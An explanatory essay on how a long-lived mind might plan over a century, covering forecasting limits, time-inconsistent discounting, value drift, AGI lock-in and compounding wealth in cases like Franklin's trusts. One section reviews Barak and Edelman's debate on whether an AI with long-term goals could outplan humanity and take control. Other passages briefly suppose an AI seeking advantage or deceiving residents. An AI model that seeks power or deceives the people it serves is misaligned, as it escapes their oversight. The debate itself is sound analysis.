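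These problems favour short plans because any of five states can follow each move, so the effects of a choice soon fade. Planning only a short way ahead would do much more harm in a problem with one irreversible early decision. In *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, Jiang, Singh and Tewari study agents with accurate models and find that the possible loss from planning less far ahead depends on how rewards vary and how states follow one another.

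More computing can also lengthen the useful planning horizon. In a second test, the agent had an accurate simulator but could run only 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 simulated futures before each move. An intermediate planning depth always scored best, and that depth increased with the number of simulations. A fast mind could run far more simulations than a slow one, but it would still have to wait for real events to check whether its simulator was right.

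An agent can also find a good planning horizon by trial. It sets aside part of its data, plans with the rest using different values of γ, and checks which value does best on the part it set aside. In these experiments the method came close to the best fixed value at every data size. For a century-long plan, the same check would require records covering many centuries, and the world would have to still work the way it did when they were made.

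### Human forecasts up to 25 years ahead

People's long-range forecasts show which parts of the world stay predictable, but few are usable. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* examined past forecasting exercises and found it hard to learn much from them, partly because forecasters often worded their predictions too vaguely to score. Some predictions were precise, such as one from 1980 that put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, within about 4% of the true figure.

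The best direct evidence comes from Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*. In 1988 and 1997 they asked forecasters how likely particular countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers, and prove it with a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible secessions and border changes. The lists excluded implausible candidates such as Iceland. Over 25 years, change occurred in 5 of the 42 nuclear cases and 9 of the 40 border cases.

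The 1988 group had 13 forecasters, four of them specialists in nuclear weapons. The 1997 group had 34, including 11 specialists in nuclear proliferation and nine in borders or secession. The researchers compared the specialists with the other forecasters, and both with simple rules. One rule always predicted no change. Another gave every case the same probability of change, equal to the actual average frequency, which nobody could have known in advance.

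They scored each forecast by squaring the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. The last row below is calculated from the numbers of cases that changed.

| | Nuclear status | Borders and secession |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists' average error | 0.034 | 0.097 |
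| Other forecasters' average error | 0.057 | 0.092 |
| Error added by each extra year | 0.002 | 0.005 |
| Error at 25 years from using the true average | 0.105 | 0.174 |

Errors grew with how far ahead people forecast on both subjects, but two and a half times faster for borders, where specialists did no better than anyone else. The fitted trends imply errors at 25 years of about 0.06 for nuclear specialists, 0.08 for other forecasters on the same questions, and 0.16 for everyone on borders. The nuclear specialists were thus still clearly more accurate than a forecast of the true average, while the border forecasters were only slightly more accurate than one.

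Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge the study's weaknesses. It was small, and most forecasters rushed through the nuclear questions in about an hour. They could answer only in steps of 10%, so 65% of their answers were zero. The researchers chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a reasonable chance of success, so forecasts of faster-moving politics would probably be less accurate. The specialists' lead also depended on how events turned out. It would have widened if Iran had acquired nuclear weapons by 2022 and disappeared if there had been a nuclear war.

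Twenty-five years is still only a quarter of a century. The 1997 group also estimated the chance of nuclear war over 100 years, but nobody can finish scoring those estimates until 2097.

### What a sensible century-long plan contains

Suppose a long-lived mind wants a coastal city to be habitable in 2126. It can't predict how far the sea will rise, how people will build, or who will govern. It can still acquire things that would help in almost any case, such as savings spread over several countries, engineering knowledge and good relations with the residents. But money kept in reserve can't be used to build anything in the meantime.

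The mind also needs to keep options open, because a cheap action that preserves a choice can be worth more than an expensive one that makes the choice too early. For example, it might buy a strip of land behind the beach and keep it free of houses to leave room for a wall later. If it let developers build there, it would have to buy out and demolish a whole district before it could build the wall.

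The mind can then decide in stages. This year it installs tide gauges and buys the land. In 2046 it reviews the measurements and decides whether to build. A later review can set the height of any extension. *How long is long enough?* (2024), which studies energy storage, gives an exact test of how far ahead to look at each stage. The planner must look as far as the "forecast horizon", the point beyond which no future prices would change today's best decision. If buying the land is right whether the sea rises half a metre or two metres, the mind has looked far enough ahead for this year's purchase, even though it cares about 2126.

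A simple example shows what waiting for information can be worth. A wall costs £10 million whether the mind builds it now or in 2046, and floods can't threaten the city before 2060. There is a 50% chance that the sea will rise quickly, in which case the wall prevents £30 million of damage. If the sea rises slowly, the wall prevents none. The gauges will show which case is true by 2046. Leaving discounting aside:

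- Building now is worth 0.5 × £30 million − £10 million = £5 million.
- Waiting, then building only if the sea is rising quickly, is worth 0.5 × (£30 million − £10 million) = £10 million.

Waiting is therefore worth £5 million, because it has a 50% chance of saving the cost of a useless wall. The mind should pay no more than that for the gauges, if without them it would know no more in 2046 than it does now.

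The calculation assumes that the mind will still be able to act in 2046. If its hazard rate is 2% a year, it has a 67% chance of lasting that long. Waiting is then worth only £1.7 million more than building now, assuming nobody else would build the wall in its place. At a hazard rate of about 3.5%, this advantage disappears, while at 0.01% nearly all of the £5 million remains. A long-lived mind can therefore wait for information that would come too late for a person of seventy. But a mind can also wait to gain an advantage over others, and outsiders may find it hard to tell the two motives apart.

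Delay has other dangers. If putting off the wall doubled its cost to £20 million, waiting would be no better than building now. Small yearly risks also add up to more than people tend to expect. Tetlock and colleagues calculate that a 1% chance of nuclear war each year, independent of other years, becomes a 63% chance over a century.

### Whether foresight would give an AI the advantage

The computer scientists Barak and Edelman question the common fear that an AI with long-term goals would outplan humanity and take control. They argue that such an AI should be compared with people aided by short-term AI systems, which do tasks like writing software or designing a bridge when asked. The AI would need a large advantage over people with this help, and Barak and Edelman doubt that long-term planning would provide one, because prediction has limits.

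Their main reason is that, beyond some point in the future, greater ability no longer improves forecasts. Elaborate weather models beat simple ones for forecasts a few days ahead, but not beyond that. In business or politics, a planner who mapped out a vast tree of moves and countermoves would soon face an event they hadn't foreseen. They imagine a firm with a human chief executive and AI engineers competing against one run entirely by AI. The AI engineers would be extremely useful, but an AI chief executive might be little better than a human one.

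They also cite Swedish army entrance examinations, in which chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average and doctors about 1.2, though the executives earned three times as much. Their third reason is that if an AI in training receives a reward only at the end of a long series of actions, and any action may lead to a dead end, it will rarely reach a reward to learn from. With a 1% risk of a dead end per action, it would complete 100 actions 37% of the time, and 1,000 actions about once in 23,000 attempts.

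On LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, Vanessa Kosoy replied that chaos erases information in systems that stay within fixed limits, whereas wealth and technology have kept growing over long periods. She also argued that fast processes steer slower ones, so a planner can start from the slow changes it wants and work back to what it should do today. Barak answered that simple rules already capture most of what is predictable in the long run. The forecasting study partly supports both of them, since specialist knowledge still improved forecasts many years ahead about nuclear weapons but not about borders.

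The evidence from chief executives is weaker. Commenters pointed out that firms also choose leaders for charisma and other qualities, which lowers the leaders' average on any single trait even if having more of that trait always helps. In the Swedish figures, executives of larger firms scored higher than those of smaller ones. Differences among people may also be weak evidence about a mind far outside the human range. Edelman agreed that this might be the weakest part of the essay.

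Another commenter accepted much of the argument but denied that a dangerous AI would need superhuman long-range planning. The commenter argued that an AI trained on short tasks could still acquire a simple long-term goal, and that language models already learn a good deal about how the world changes over years by predicting the next word. Someone else noted that a competitor often needs to be only one step ahead. The essayists replied that an AI no better than people at long-term planning would be one more power-seeking actor in a world that already has many. Edelman also accepted that their case should lower estimates of the probability of catastrophe but does not rule it out.

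Barak and Edelman's argument is strongest against intricate plans and weaker against a plan like the one for the coastal city, which relies on general resources, open options and frequent revision. An AI that was better than its rivals at earning money or finding software flaws this month could carry out the early stages of many long plans without predicting events in 2126. People with short-term AI systems could follow the same kind of plan, so a lot would depend on who controlled the more capable systems.

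### What METR's time horizon measures

Barak and Edelman wrote in the days of GPT-3, and AI systems can now complete much longer tasks. The best-known measure of this comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, usually by paying experts to do it, and fits a curve to an AI's success rate as the tasks get longer. The AI's "50% time horizon" is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time.

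In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which reached at least 16 hours. METR warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything above that, so the true figure could be considerably higher. As of August, METR's update log had no later entry.

METR describes this "time horizon" as a measure of task difficulty. It doesn't measure how long an AI can work alone, since AI systems usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do. It also doesn't measure how far ahead a system cares. A system could complete a 16-hour task while caring about nothing that happens after the task ends, and another that failed at a one-hour task could still want something to happen in 2126.

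The tasks also differ from real-world long-range planning. They are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR found that AI systems did worse on messier work. A plan for a coastal city would depend on people whose behaviour might change, and nobody could score the result for a century. But a far-off aim may require little work. Planting the oaks takes an afternoon, so METR's method would count it as a task of a few hours.

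## Keeping the same aims for centuries

A plan to grow oaks for a century works only if somebody keeps wanting the trees to stand. As a possible felling date approaches, the planter may change her mind about whether to fell the trees or wait, even if nothing unexpected has happened. Or her heirs may want something else, which is a case of value drift, an unplanned change in the aims of an agent or its successors.

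### Plans that reverse themselves

A plan is time consistent if the agent still prefers it when the time comes to carry out its later steps. Suppose a long-lived mind owns a forest that will yield 100 units of value if the mind cuts down the trees in year 50, or 150 if it waits until year 60. The mind discounts the future hyperbolically, multiplying the value of an outcome t years away by 1/(1 + 0.1t).

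| Judged from | 100 units in year 50 | 150 units in year 60 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 100/6 = 16.7 | 150/7 = 21.4 | Wait |
| Year 40 | 100/2 = 50 | 150/3 = 50 | Tie |
| Year 50 | 100 | 150/2 = 75 | Fell now |

Today, the extra ten years of waiting lower the weight the mind gives the timber by only a seventh, and 50% more timber easily makes up for that. By year 50, the same ten years cut the weight in half, and 50% more timber is no longer enough. This change comes only from the passage of time, since the mind has learned nothing new about the wood and still discounts delays along the same curve.

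An agent that discounts at a constant 3% a year never reverses in this way. Whenever it compares the two dates, the ten extra years reduce the weight by 26%, so it always prefers to wait. At 5% it would always prefer to fell in year 50. The economist Robert Strotz proved in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955) that only constant-rate, or exponential, discounting has this property. If λ(d) is the weight at a delay of d years, the mind today compares years 50 and 60 by the ratio λ(60)/λ(50), and in year 50 it compares them by λ(10)/λ(0). It is sure to keep its plan only if these ratios are equal, and the same must hold for every pair of dates and every time it might reconsider. That requires the weight to fall by the same percentage every year.

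The proof concerns weights that depend on delay, since weights that depend on the calendar date can take any shape without causing a reversal. Strotz's example is that he may value champagne more on his birthday, 26 September, than on other days, however far off the birthday is. He also assumed that outcomes are certain, that their values add up over time, and that the value of an outcome at its own date doesn't depend on when the agent judges it.

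Sozou showed that a mind can have a hyperbolic curve merely because it doesn't know its hazard rate. Suppose the mind is perfectly patient but thinks the wood faces some fixed yearly risk of destruction, which it puts at 10% on average, with low rates more likely than high ones. It starts with the same weights as before. But if the wood is still standing in year 50, the true risk is probably low, and the mind now puts the chance of the wood lasting another ten years at 6/7. Waiting is then worth 129 units, compared with 100 for not waiting, so the mind keeps to its plan. Two minds with identical curves today can therefore act differently in year 50, depending on whether the curve comes from impatience or from uncertainty about the risk.

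In *The Logical Consistency of Time Inconsistency*, Galperti and Strulovici (2013) argue that a properly forward-looking agent must care about its overall well-being at every future date, rather than just add up its enjoyment date by date, and that such an agent is necessarily time inconsistent. For example, suppose a mind's well-being is this year's enjoyment, plus 0.4 of next year's well-being, plus 0.16 of the well-being of the year after, and so on. Enjoyment two years away counts twice, once directly and once as part of next year's well-being. The weights on enjoyment this year and in the next three years are 1, 0.4, 0.32 and 0.256. They fall by 60% over the first year and by 20% over each later one, so every year the mind will be tempted to put off saving until the next.

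Reversals can also cost a mind money. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* notes that a consumer with changing tastes is generally vulnerable to a "money pump", a series of trades that each look attractive but together leave the consumer poorer. A trader could charge the mind a small fee today to exchange 100 units in year 50 for 150 in year 60, and another fee in year 45 to reverse the trade.

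### Binding, planning around or changing a later self

Suppose the mind hasn't planted the wood yet, and planting costs 20 units today. By today's weights, the wood is worth 21.4 units if it stands until year 60 and 16.7 if the mind fells it in year 50. A mind that doesn't foresee its change of mind will plant the wood expecting to gain 1.4 units, but will then fell it early and lose 3.3.

A mind that does foresee it can bind itself, which Strotz called precommitment. It could hand the trees to a trustee with orders not to fell them before year 60, and it would pay up to 1.4 units today for this service. Or it could sign a contract with a fine for felling early. Just over 25 units would be enough, because in year 50 felling is worth 100 to it and waiting is worth 75. People bind themselves in much the same way when they use savings plans that pay poor interest. Strotz took his own salary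 in twelve monthly instalments instead of nine, although he could have earned interest by taking it sooner.

He thought people would bind themselves more often if they knew what they would later want and what chances they would have. Because they don't, they also give things up to keep their options open. In the coastal city example, a mind that bound itself in 2026 to build the sea wall in 2046 could not use twenty years of tide measurements. It could instead bind itself to build only if the sea had risen by a set amount, but then it would have to think of every relevant fact in advance. Forethought's *Better Futures* includes explicitly temporary commitments among its ways of keeping options open.

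If the mind can't bind itself to a plan, it can choose the best plan that its later self will carry out. In this case that means not planting at all, although its later self would have been glad of the timber. To an observer, it would look like a mind that didn't care about year 60.

It could also change its preferences. Strotz believed that upbringing changes some people's preferences so that they discount at a constant rate, while others only learn to behave as if they did, and occasionally lapse. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), from Forethought, suggests that digital people could choose their preferences precisely by altering the code or network weights that hold them.

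The mind would then have to choose its new preferences. Any constant discount rate below about 4% would preserve its plan to wait until year 60. But by its present standards, it would do better to tie its present weights to calendar dates, so that year 50 always counted for 1/6 and year 60 for 1/7. These weights would never reverse, because they wouldn't depend on the date of judgment. But the mind's preferences on one day would then govern all its later ones. Forethought points out that some changes would also prevent their own reversal, as when someone chooses to obey a religious teacher and to keep wanting to obey. If the mind made a change of that kind hastily, the change could last for the rest of the mind's existence.

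### Drift from one generation to the next

So far, people have pursued very long-term aims only by passing them from one generation to the next. Suppose that each generation lasts 25 years and keeps the founding aims with a fixed probability, whatever earlier generations did. The chance that the aims last is then that probability raised to the power of the number of generations.

| Time | Generations | Kept with probability 0.95 each | Kept with probability 0.99 each |
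|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 4 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| 250 years | 10 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 500 years | 20 | 0.36 | 0.82 |
| 1,000 years | 40 | 0.13 | 0.67 |

For the aims to have a 90% chance of lasting a millennium, each handover could have at most about a 1 in 380 chance of failing. Fewer handovers also help. If each holder of the aims lived for a century, and each handover still succeeded with probability 0.95, the aims would survive a millennium with probability 0.60. That assumes the holders never change during their lives, but people do change because of age, hunger, social pressure and new arguments.

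These probabilities are illustrative, and history gives only a rough idea of the real ones. *AGI and Lock-in* (Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, Forethought, 2023) cites the economist Bryan Caplan's view that succession was by far the largest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But it also cites an analysis by Sandberg, which estimates that the average dictator would have ruled only about four years longer if people didn't age. On those figures, most dictators lose power for other reasons long before old age would remove them.

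There is better evidence on how long states survive. In *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), Marten Scheffer and colleagues studied states using methods for measuring the risk of death in ageing people. The sample covered 324 premodern states over five millennia, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*. Whereas a person's risk of dying keeps doubling every six or seven years, a state's risk of ending rose over its first 200 years and then levelled off, which allowed some states to last for millennia.

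Sandberg said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that civilisations, by contrast, don't seem to become more likely to collapse as they age, so they probably fall through bad luck rather than accumulated decay. Both claims may be true, since a civilisation can outlive many states. If Scheffer and colleagues' pattern still held, a long-lived mind would be safer partnering for the next fifty years with a young state than with one approaching its second century, but age would make no difference if the risk were constant.

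Neither claim is about aims, and a state can survive by giving up its aims. In a University of Exeter statement about the study of ageing states, one of the researchers said that some societies came through crises and lived much longer, "but they had to reinvent themselves in the process." The chance that a state still exists after 500 years is therefore at best an upper limit on the chance that it still pursues its founders' aims. Firms, churches and foundations may have quite different lifespans from premodern states, which could end through conquest.

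### The case that digital minds could hold their aims

An institution's founding aims drift partly because each generation learns them from the one before. Finnveden and colleagues argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, would remove this problem. They claim that institutions run by AGI could faithfully pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. They say much less about how likely anyone is to use AGI this way.

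The first step is to preserve the aims in enough detail, and writing preserves little. Nobody today can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think of a moral problem that a new technology has created. If the founders instead stored a whole mind, either an emulation of a person or an AI that had studied their wishes at length, later generations could question it about cases the founders never considered.

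Next, the stored mind must not decay. Digital data consists of separate symbols, so a computer can keep several copies of each one, compare them and restore any that differ from the majority. If each copy has a 1% chance of being wrong at each check, and errors are independent, the majority of three copies is wrong about once in 3,400 checks. With five copies, that falls to about once in 100,000, and each further pair lowers it by a similar factor. An earthquake could destroy every copy in one building, so the institution would also keep copies in many places.

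But error correction can't stop a mind from changing as it learns, and a mind that acts in the world has to learn. Finnveden and colleagues therefore want the institution to restart the stored original whenever an important or unfamiliar question arises. *Persistent Path-Dependence* compares this to a Supreme Court that could ask James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what the American constitution meant. This would keep errors from building up. If the original gave a wrong answer 5% of the time, it would still be wrong only 5% of the time after a millennium, whereas the chain of generations in the table would by then have an 87% chance of having lost the founding aims.

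The restarted originals couldn't do all the institution's work, because much of it requires experience. Finnveden and colleagues suggest resetting AI workers to a tested state whenever a task allows it. For other tasks, copies that have learned less would supervise those that have learned more, and could veto anything dangerous. Several copies with different histories could also vote on a decision, which would cancel out random drift.

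Finally, the institution has to avoid being overthrown. If it were staffed by AI that shared its aims, it would not depend, as governments do, on soldiers and officials who may change sides. Finnveden and colleagues assume here that the institution already has uncontested economic and military dominance.

They regard the arguments about storage and about protection from rivals as solid. They are less sure that developers can give an AI the intended aims, or that its aims would stay fixed as it learned, and they don't claim to have ruled out every source of drift. But they think the version of the problem that must be solved is easier than the one AI developers face today, because AI at about human level would be enough and a dominant institution could use checks that are too slow and expensive for a firm with competitors.

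Holden Karnofsky, who argued earlier that AI could make societies stable for billions of years, called his own treatment of the idea "pretty hand-wavy" in *Weak point in "Most important century"* (2021). *AGI and Lock-in* is much more thorough, but its argument is still based on how computers work.

### Why perfect copies may not be enough

An exact copy of a mind has stable aims only if the original did. Developers can already copy a language model perfectly, but the same model may give different answers about waiting for money when its instructions or the order of the options change.

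New situations are a problem even for a mind with clear aims. Suppose the founders in 2026 ask a mind to keep the coastal city habitable for its people. By 2326, most of the city's people might be emulations that have no use for dry land. The original mind, if restored, would need to learn about three centuries of change before it could say whether the founders' wish still called for a sea wall, and what it learned might alter its aims. The order and wording of the briefing could also affect its answer, which would give power to whoever wrote the briefing.

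Finnveden and colleagues propose two tests. One is to give several copies the same facts in different orders and see whether they agree. The other is to give a less-informed copy a fair summary of the better-informed copy's reasoning and see whether it objects. The second test may also reject genuine discoveries, which I think is a serious weakness. A copy from 2026 could object to a sound conclusion only because it hadn't followed the reasoning that led there.

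An institution that couldn't resolve such a disagreement might choose a safe but mediocre option, or avoid the subject from then on. In the extreme case, it could halt philosophy and technological progress. Only an institution without serious rivals could do that safely. Japan, while it was largely isolated, almost completely suppressed the use of guns, but its government rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. A long-lived mind with competitors would likewise have to keep adopting new methods, and some of these might give it new aims.

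Copies also protect best against accidents that strike one place at a time. Sandberg likewise thinks civilisations should have backups in case one collapses. But identical minds have the same flaws, so one computer attack might disable them all. Finnveden and colleagues name cybersecurity as their main uncertainty about whether a dominant institution could prevent worldwide destruction. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), Robin Hanson argues that even a power that dominated Earth would face alien competitors in roughly a billion years. This counts against claims that aims could last forever, but it hardly matters to a plan for a few centuries.

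A mind might also have good reasons to let its aims change, since they could be mistaken. Forethought considers whether moral progress depends on new people who grow up without their elders' convictions, as the physicist Max Planck suggested of scientific progress. If so, a society that designed its successors to agree with it would also preserve its errors. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could resist all changes except those from a few sources it endorsed, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. They add that reflection might lead all minds to similar conclusions, in which case only institutions that refused to reflect could keep very different aims.

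Sandberg accepts that he would become a different person over a very long life, and doesn't mind as long as he endorses every step. But forty successive versions of a person could each approve of a small change, and the first might still be horrified by the fortieth. A mind must therefore decide whether each change needs the approval of its current self or its original one. Relying on its current self lets it correct its mistakes but may leave it with any aims at all, while relying on its original self preserves its aims along with any mistakes in them.

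### When one side's values move

Suppose the mind and the city council agree in 2026 to keep the land behind the beach free of houses. In 2126 the mind still wants exactly what it wanted in 2026. If each of four generations of residents keeps the original aims with probability 0.95, there is a 19% chance that the residents no longer hold them by 2126. They may care more about cheap housing than about floods. The mind will then think people are abandoning an agreement although the reasons for it still hold, while the residents, none of whom took part in the agreement, will think a machine is enforcing the wishes of people who have died.

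Neither side has to be dishonest for this to happen. Strotz found the same difficulty within a single life when he asked what to do about an irrevocable trust whose maker later wants to revoke it. He compared a person over time to a family of brothers in which the eldest always controls the estate, and each year the eldest dies and the next takes over. Each may want to limit what the later brothers can do. Strotz concluded that the principle of respecting a person's own choices fails here, because it doesn't specify the date at which the person's wishes should count. The same question arises if the city wants something different in 2126 from what it wanted in 2026.

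The mind's own aims could also change. After decades of reflection, it might decide that the land should become a marsh, while the residents still relied on the written agreement. A mind with the hyperbolic curve described earlier could turn against its own plan without any outside event prompting it. In either case, the residents would struggle to tell whether the mind had thought carefully, drifted, or deceived them from the start.

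A stored copy of the mind as it was in 2026 could help establish what it meant at the time, but not whether the agreement should bind people born later. The two sides could instead let the agreement lapse every 25 years unless both renewed it. That would expose disagreements within a generation, but the mind could no longer count on having the land in 2126.

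## How patience builds wealth and bargaining power

If the mind and the city council renew their agreement every 25 years, the mind may be richer each time they meet. A patient owner reinvests more of its returns, so over centuries a small difference in patience can become a large difference in wealth.

In his 1928 paper on saving, Ramsey conjectured that a society whose members discount the future at different rates would split into two classes, with the thrifty enjoying all they could want and everyone else living at subsistence level. Robert Becker proved a version of this in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium* (1980). In his model, once the economy reaches a steady state, where nothing changes from year to year, the most patient household owns all the capital and the others live on their wages.

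The Ramsey formula shows why. In a market where people can invest freely, r is also the return on capital, and rearranging the formula gives the yearly growth of a household's consumption:

g = (r − ρ)/η.

A household with a discount rate below the return on capital saves and gets richer, while one with a discount rate above the return lives partly off its savings. Suppose capital earns 5%, and a patient household discounts at 1% and an impatient one at 3%. Both save at first. As capital accumulates, each extra machine or building adds less to output, so the return falls. When it reaches 2%, the patient household is still saving but the impatient one is selling what it owns. The return settles at 1%, the patient household's discount rate, and by then the impatient household has sold everything it owned.

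Becker's result depends on several assumptions:

- Households last forever, or parents care about their descendants as they care about themselves.
- Each household discounts at a constant rate and correctly foresees wages and returns.
- One household is more patient than all the others.
- Nobody can borrow against future wages.
- Markets are competitive, and there are no taxes, thefts or accidents.

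The proof describes the steady state but doesn't guarantee that an economy will reach it. Becker and the mathematician Ciprian Foias later showed that such an economy can also cycle endlessly. The impatient households also still earn wages, which make up more than half of income in most rich countries. But if machines did nearly all the work, their owners would receive nearly all the income.

A simpler calculation shows how fast wealth could shift. Two owners each start with £1 million, have no other income and earn 5% a year. If η is 1, each spends a yearly share of its fortune equal to its discount rate, which is 1% for the patient owner and 3% for the other. Their fortunes then grow at 4% and 2%, and after t years the patient owner holds this share of their combined wealth:

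1/(1 + e^(−0.02t)).

That comes to 73% after 50 years, 88% after 100 and 98% after 200. These shares depend only on the gap of two percentage points, not on the 5% return.

### Franklin's experiment

Benjamin Franklin tried to make money grow for two centuries after his death. He took the idea from a 1785 parody by the French mathematician Charles-Joseph Mathon de la Cour, in which a man left a small sum to gather interest for 500 years. According to DeLeon (1993), a newspaper columnist, Franklin thanked Mathon de la Cour for a great idea and told him that he would leave money to Boston and Philadelphia.

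*The Franklin Trust* (Vierling, 1923) reprints the terms of Benjamin Franklin's bequests to Boston and Philadelphia. Each city received £1,000 to lend at 5% interest to married tradesmen under 25 who had served an apprenticeship there. Two respectable citizens had to guarantee each loan. Borrowers repaid a tenth of the principal each year, and the managers lent it out again. Franklin calculated that each fund would reach £131,000 after a century. The city would then spend £100,000 on public works and keep lending the remaining £31,000, which would grow to £4,061,000 by the end of the second century.

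The table compares this forecast with the results. It uses Vierling's exchange rate of about $4.87 to the pound, based on the gold content of the two currencies.

| | Forecast for each city | Boston | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the first century | $637,518 | $383,089 (1891) | $172,350 (1907) |
| End of the second century | $19.8 million | About $4.5 million (1990) | About $2 million (1990) |

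The 1891 Boston figure is Vierling's estimate, and the 1907 Philadelphia figure comes from Philanthropy Roundtable's *What “Miracle of Compound Interest”?*. The 1990 balances come from *Franklin invents $6.5 million squabble* (Butterfield, 1990), which reported them as the trusts ended.

Boston's fund grew by 4.46% a year in its first century, about half a percentage point less than Franklin expected, which left it 40% below his forecast. Philadelphia's fund grew by just over 3% a year until 1907.

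Butterfield quotes the historian Whitfield Bell, who attributed Boston's lead to wiser investment. That seems to explain only the first century. Philadelphia's fund held about $39,000 after the payout of 1907. If nobody added to that sum or drew on it, it grew by almost 5% a year until 1990, while Boston's remaining money grew by about 4%. Philadelphia's fund was catching up, but it had started the second century with far less.

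Inflation also accounted for much of the growth. Bell guessed that Franklin's £2,000 had the buying power of about $1 million in 1990, when the two funds together held $6.5 million. Even after allowing for the payouts halfway through, that implies real growth of only about 1.7% a year.

### Why the funds fell short

Reports from 1836 and 1837, reproduced in Appalachian State University's *Ben Franklin's Plans*, show that 112 people in Philadelphia still owed money to the fund. Of these, 19 had never repaid anything, although their loans were up to 34 years old. The managers had waited so long to demand payment that 58 of the debts might no longer be enforceable in court. Even if every borrower had paid, the fund would have held about $23,600, compared with nearly $40,000 if it had grown at 5% without interruption.

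Boston had trouble with borrowers too. Guarantors had paid some or all of the debt on at least 50 of its 91 loans since 1811. People became reluctant to act as guarantors, and by the 1830s the fund was making about one loan a year. Its treasurer put the idle money into a life insurance company, where it grew by about 5⅓% a year. Vierling adds that factories later replaced small workshops and apprenticeship almost disappeared, so hardly anyone qualified for a loan. The Christian Science Monitor's *Benjamin Franklin bankrolled 200 years of small business loans*, a review of a book by Michael Meyer, also lists incomplete records and graft among the problems.

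Boston's managers protected the money partly by giving up on its purpose. Bruce Yenawine, a historian who studied both funds for years, told DeLeon that Philadelphia's loans to individuals were closer to what Franklin wanted. Most of those loans in the last fifty years were mortgages. The final balances therefore don't measure how well each city served Franklin's aims.

Both payouts led to disputes. Franklin's heirs sued in 1891, which delayed the division of Boston's fund until 1894. Swett explains in *Guide to the Franklin Fund records* that a court then had to decide who was entitled to manage it, because the town officials Franklin had named no longer existed. The technical school the money paid for opened in 1908, seventeen years after the first century ended. In 1990 Philadelphia's mayor proposed spending the city's share on a concert with Aretha Franklin, but dropped the plan after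 public criticism.

A long-lived mind could avoid some of these failures. It could keep its own records, sue late payers in time and switch to a new kind of loan when apprenticeships disappeared. It would still have to deal with changing laws, rival claimants and courts.

### Thellusson's will and the limits on accumulation

The English merchant Peter Thellusson left land and more than £600,000 when he died in 1797. His will required his trustees to reinvest all the income until every child, grandchild and great-grandchild alive at his death had died. The descendants living at that point would divide the fortune, which people estimated would exceed £14 million.

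The courts upheld the will, but the public was outraged that none of the descendants living when Thellusson died could benefit. According to the British government's notes on the *Perpetuities and Accumulations Act 2009*, people also feared that unlimited accumulation could put enough wealth in private hands to threaten the power of the Crown. In 1800 Parliament limited how long a trust could add its income to its capital. A donor could choose among four periods, including the donor's life and the 21 years after the donor's death. At 5% a year, money grows 2.8-fold in 21 years and 131-fold in a century.

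The new law did not apply to Thellusson's own will. His descendants argued in court over who the heirs were until 1859, and the legal costs were so heavy that they inherited little more than the sum he had left.

The Scottish Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, considers the fear of vast landed estates out of date. It gives more weight to the objection to "dead hand" control, in which the dead restrict what the living can do with property. Many places have nevertheless relaxed their rules. Manitoba abolished its limits on the duration of trusts in 1983, and England and Wales removed the limit on accumulation for most trusts in 2009, although charities remain restricted. South Africa never had such limits, and the Commission found no sign that it had suffered. The Commission proposed letting courts change a private trust's purposes after 25 years if circumstances had changed, rather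 than setting a fixed time limit. This is close to the 25-year renewals suggested for the mind and the city.

Rules of this kind would hardly restrain a long-lived mind that could legally own property. The 1800 Act let people accumulate income throughout their own lives, and only death limited how long they could do so. A mind that lived for a thousand years could have reinvested its income the whole time.

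### Waqfs

Islamic endowments, known as waqfs, let wealth outlast its owner in a different way. A founder permanently dedicated property, usually land or buildings, to a purpose such as a school, a hospital or the support of the founder's descendants. Some waqfs operated for centuries, and together they came to hold a large share of the land in several parts of the Ottoman Empire. But they generally spent their income on those purposes, so their total wealth grew mainly through new gifts.

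The economic historian Timur Kuran argues that the religious status of waqfs gave their property some protection from rulers, while the founders' fixed instructions made it hard for managers to adapt. The protection eventually failed. In 1826 Sultan Mahmud II set up a ministry that took control of many waqfs and diverted part of their revenue to the state. French colonial authorities took over waqf property in Algeria, and Egypt abolished family waqfs in 1952. A large endowment was an obvious source of money for a government that needed it, even if earlier governments had respected it for centuries.

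### What stops compounding

Spending, management costs and taxes all slow the growth of wealth, and patience reduces only spending. The patient owner in the earlier example would lose its whole advantage if careless managers cost it two percentage points a year. A 1% tax on everyone's wealth would leave the gap between the two owners' growth rates unchanged. Governments could narrow that gap by taxing large fortunes more heavily or by forcing patient owners to spend. American law already requires private foundations to pay out about 5% of their assets a year, so a foundation that earns 5% doesn't grow.

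Seizure is different because it can take everything at once. If the patient owner's fortune faces a 2% chance of seizure each year, it has about a 13% chance of lasting a century. Of a thousand such fortunes, about eighteen would remain after 200 years, each probably enormous. Historians who look only at the survivors can overestimate the power of compounding.

The economist Philip Trammell argues that a donor who cares equally about people at every date should often invest and give later, especially because impatient donors and governments already favour the present. Waiting helps more people only if the investment grows faster than the cost of helping them, which rises as the world gets richer. If investments earn 5% a year and the cost of helping someone rises by 2%, a pound invested for a century helps about 18 times as many people as a pound given now.

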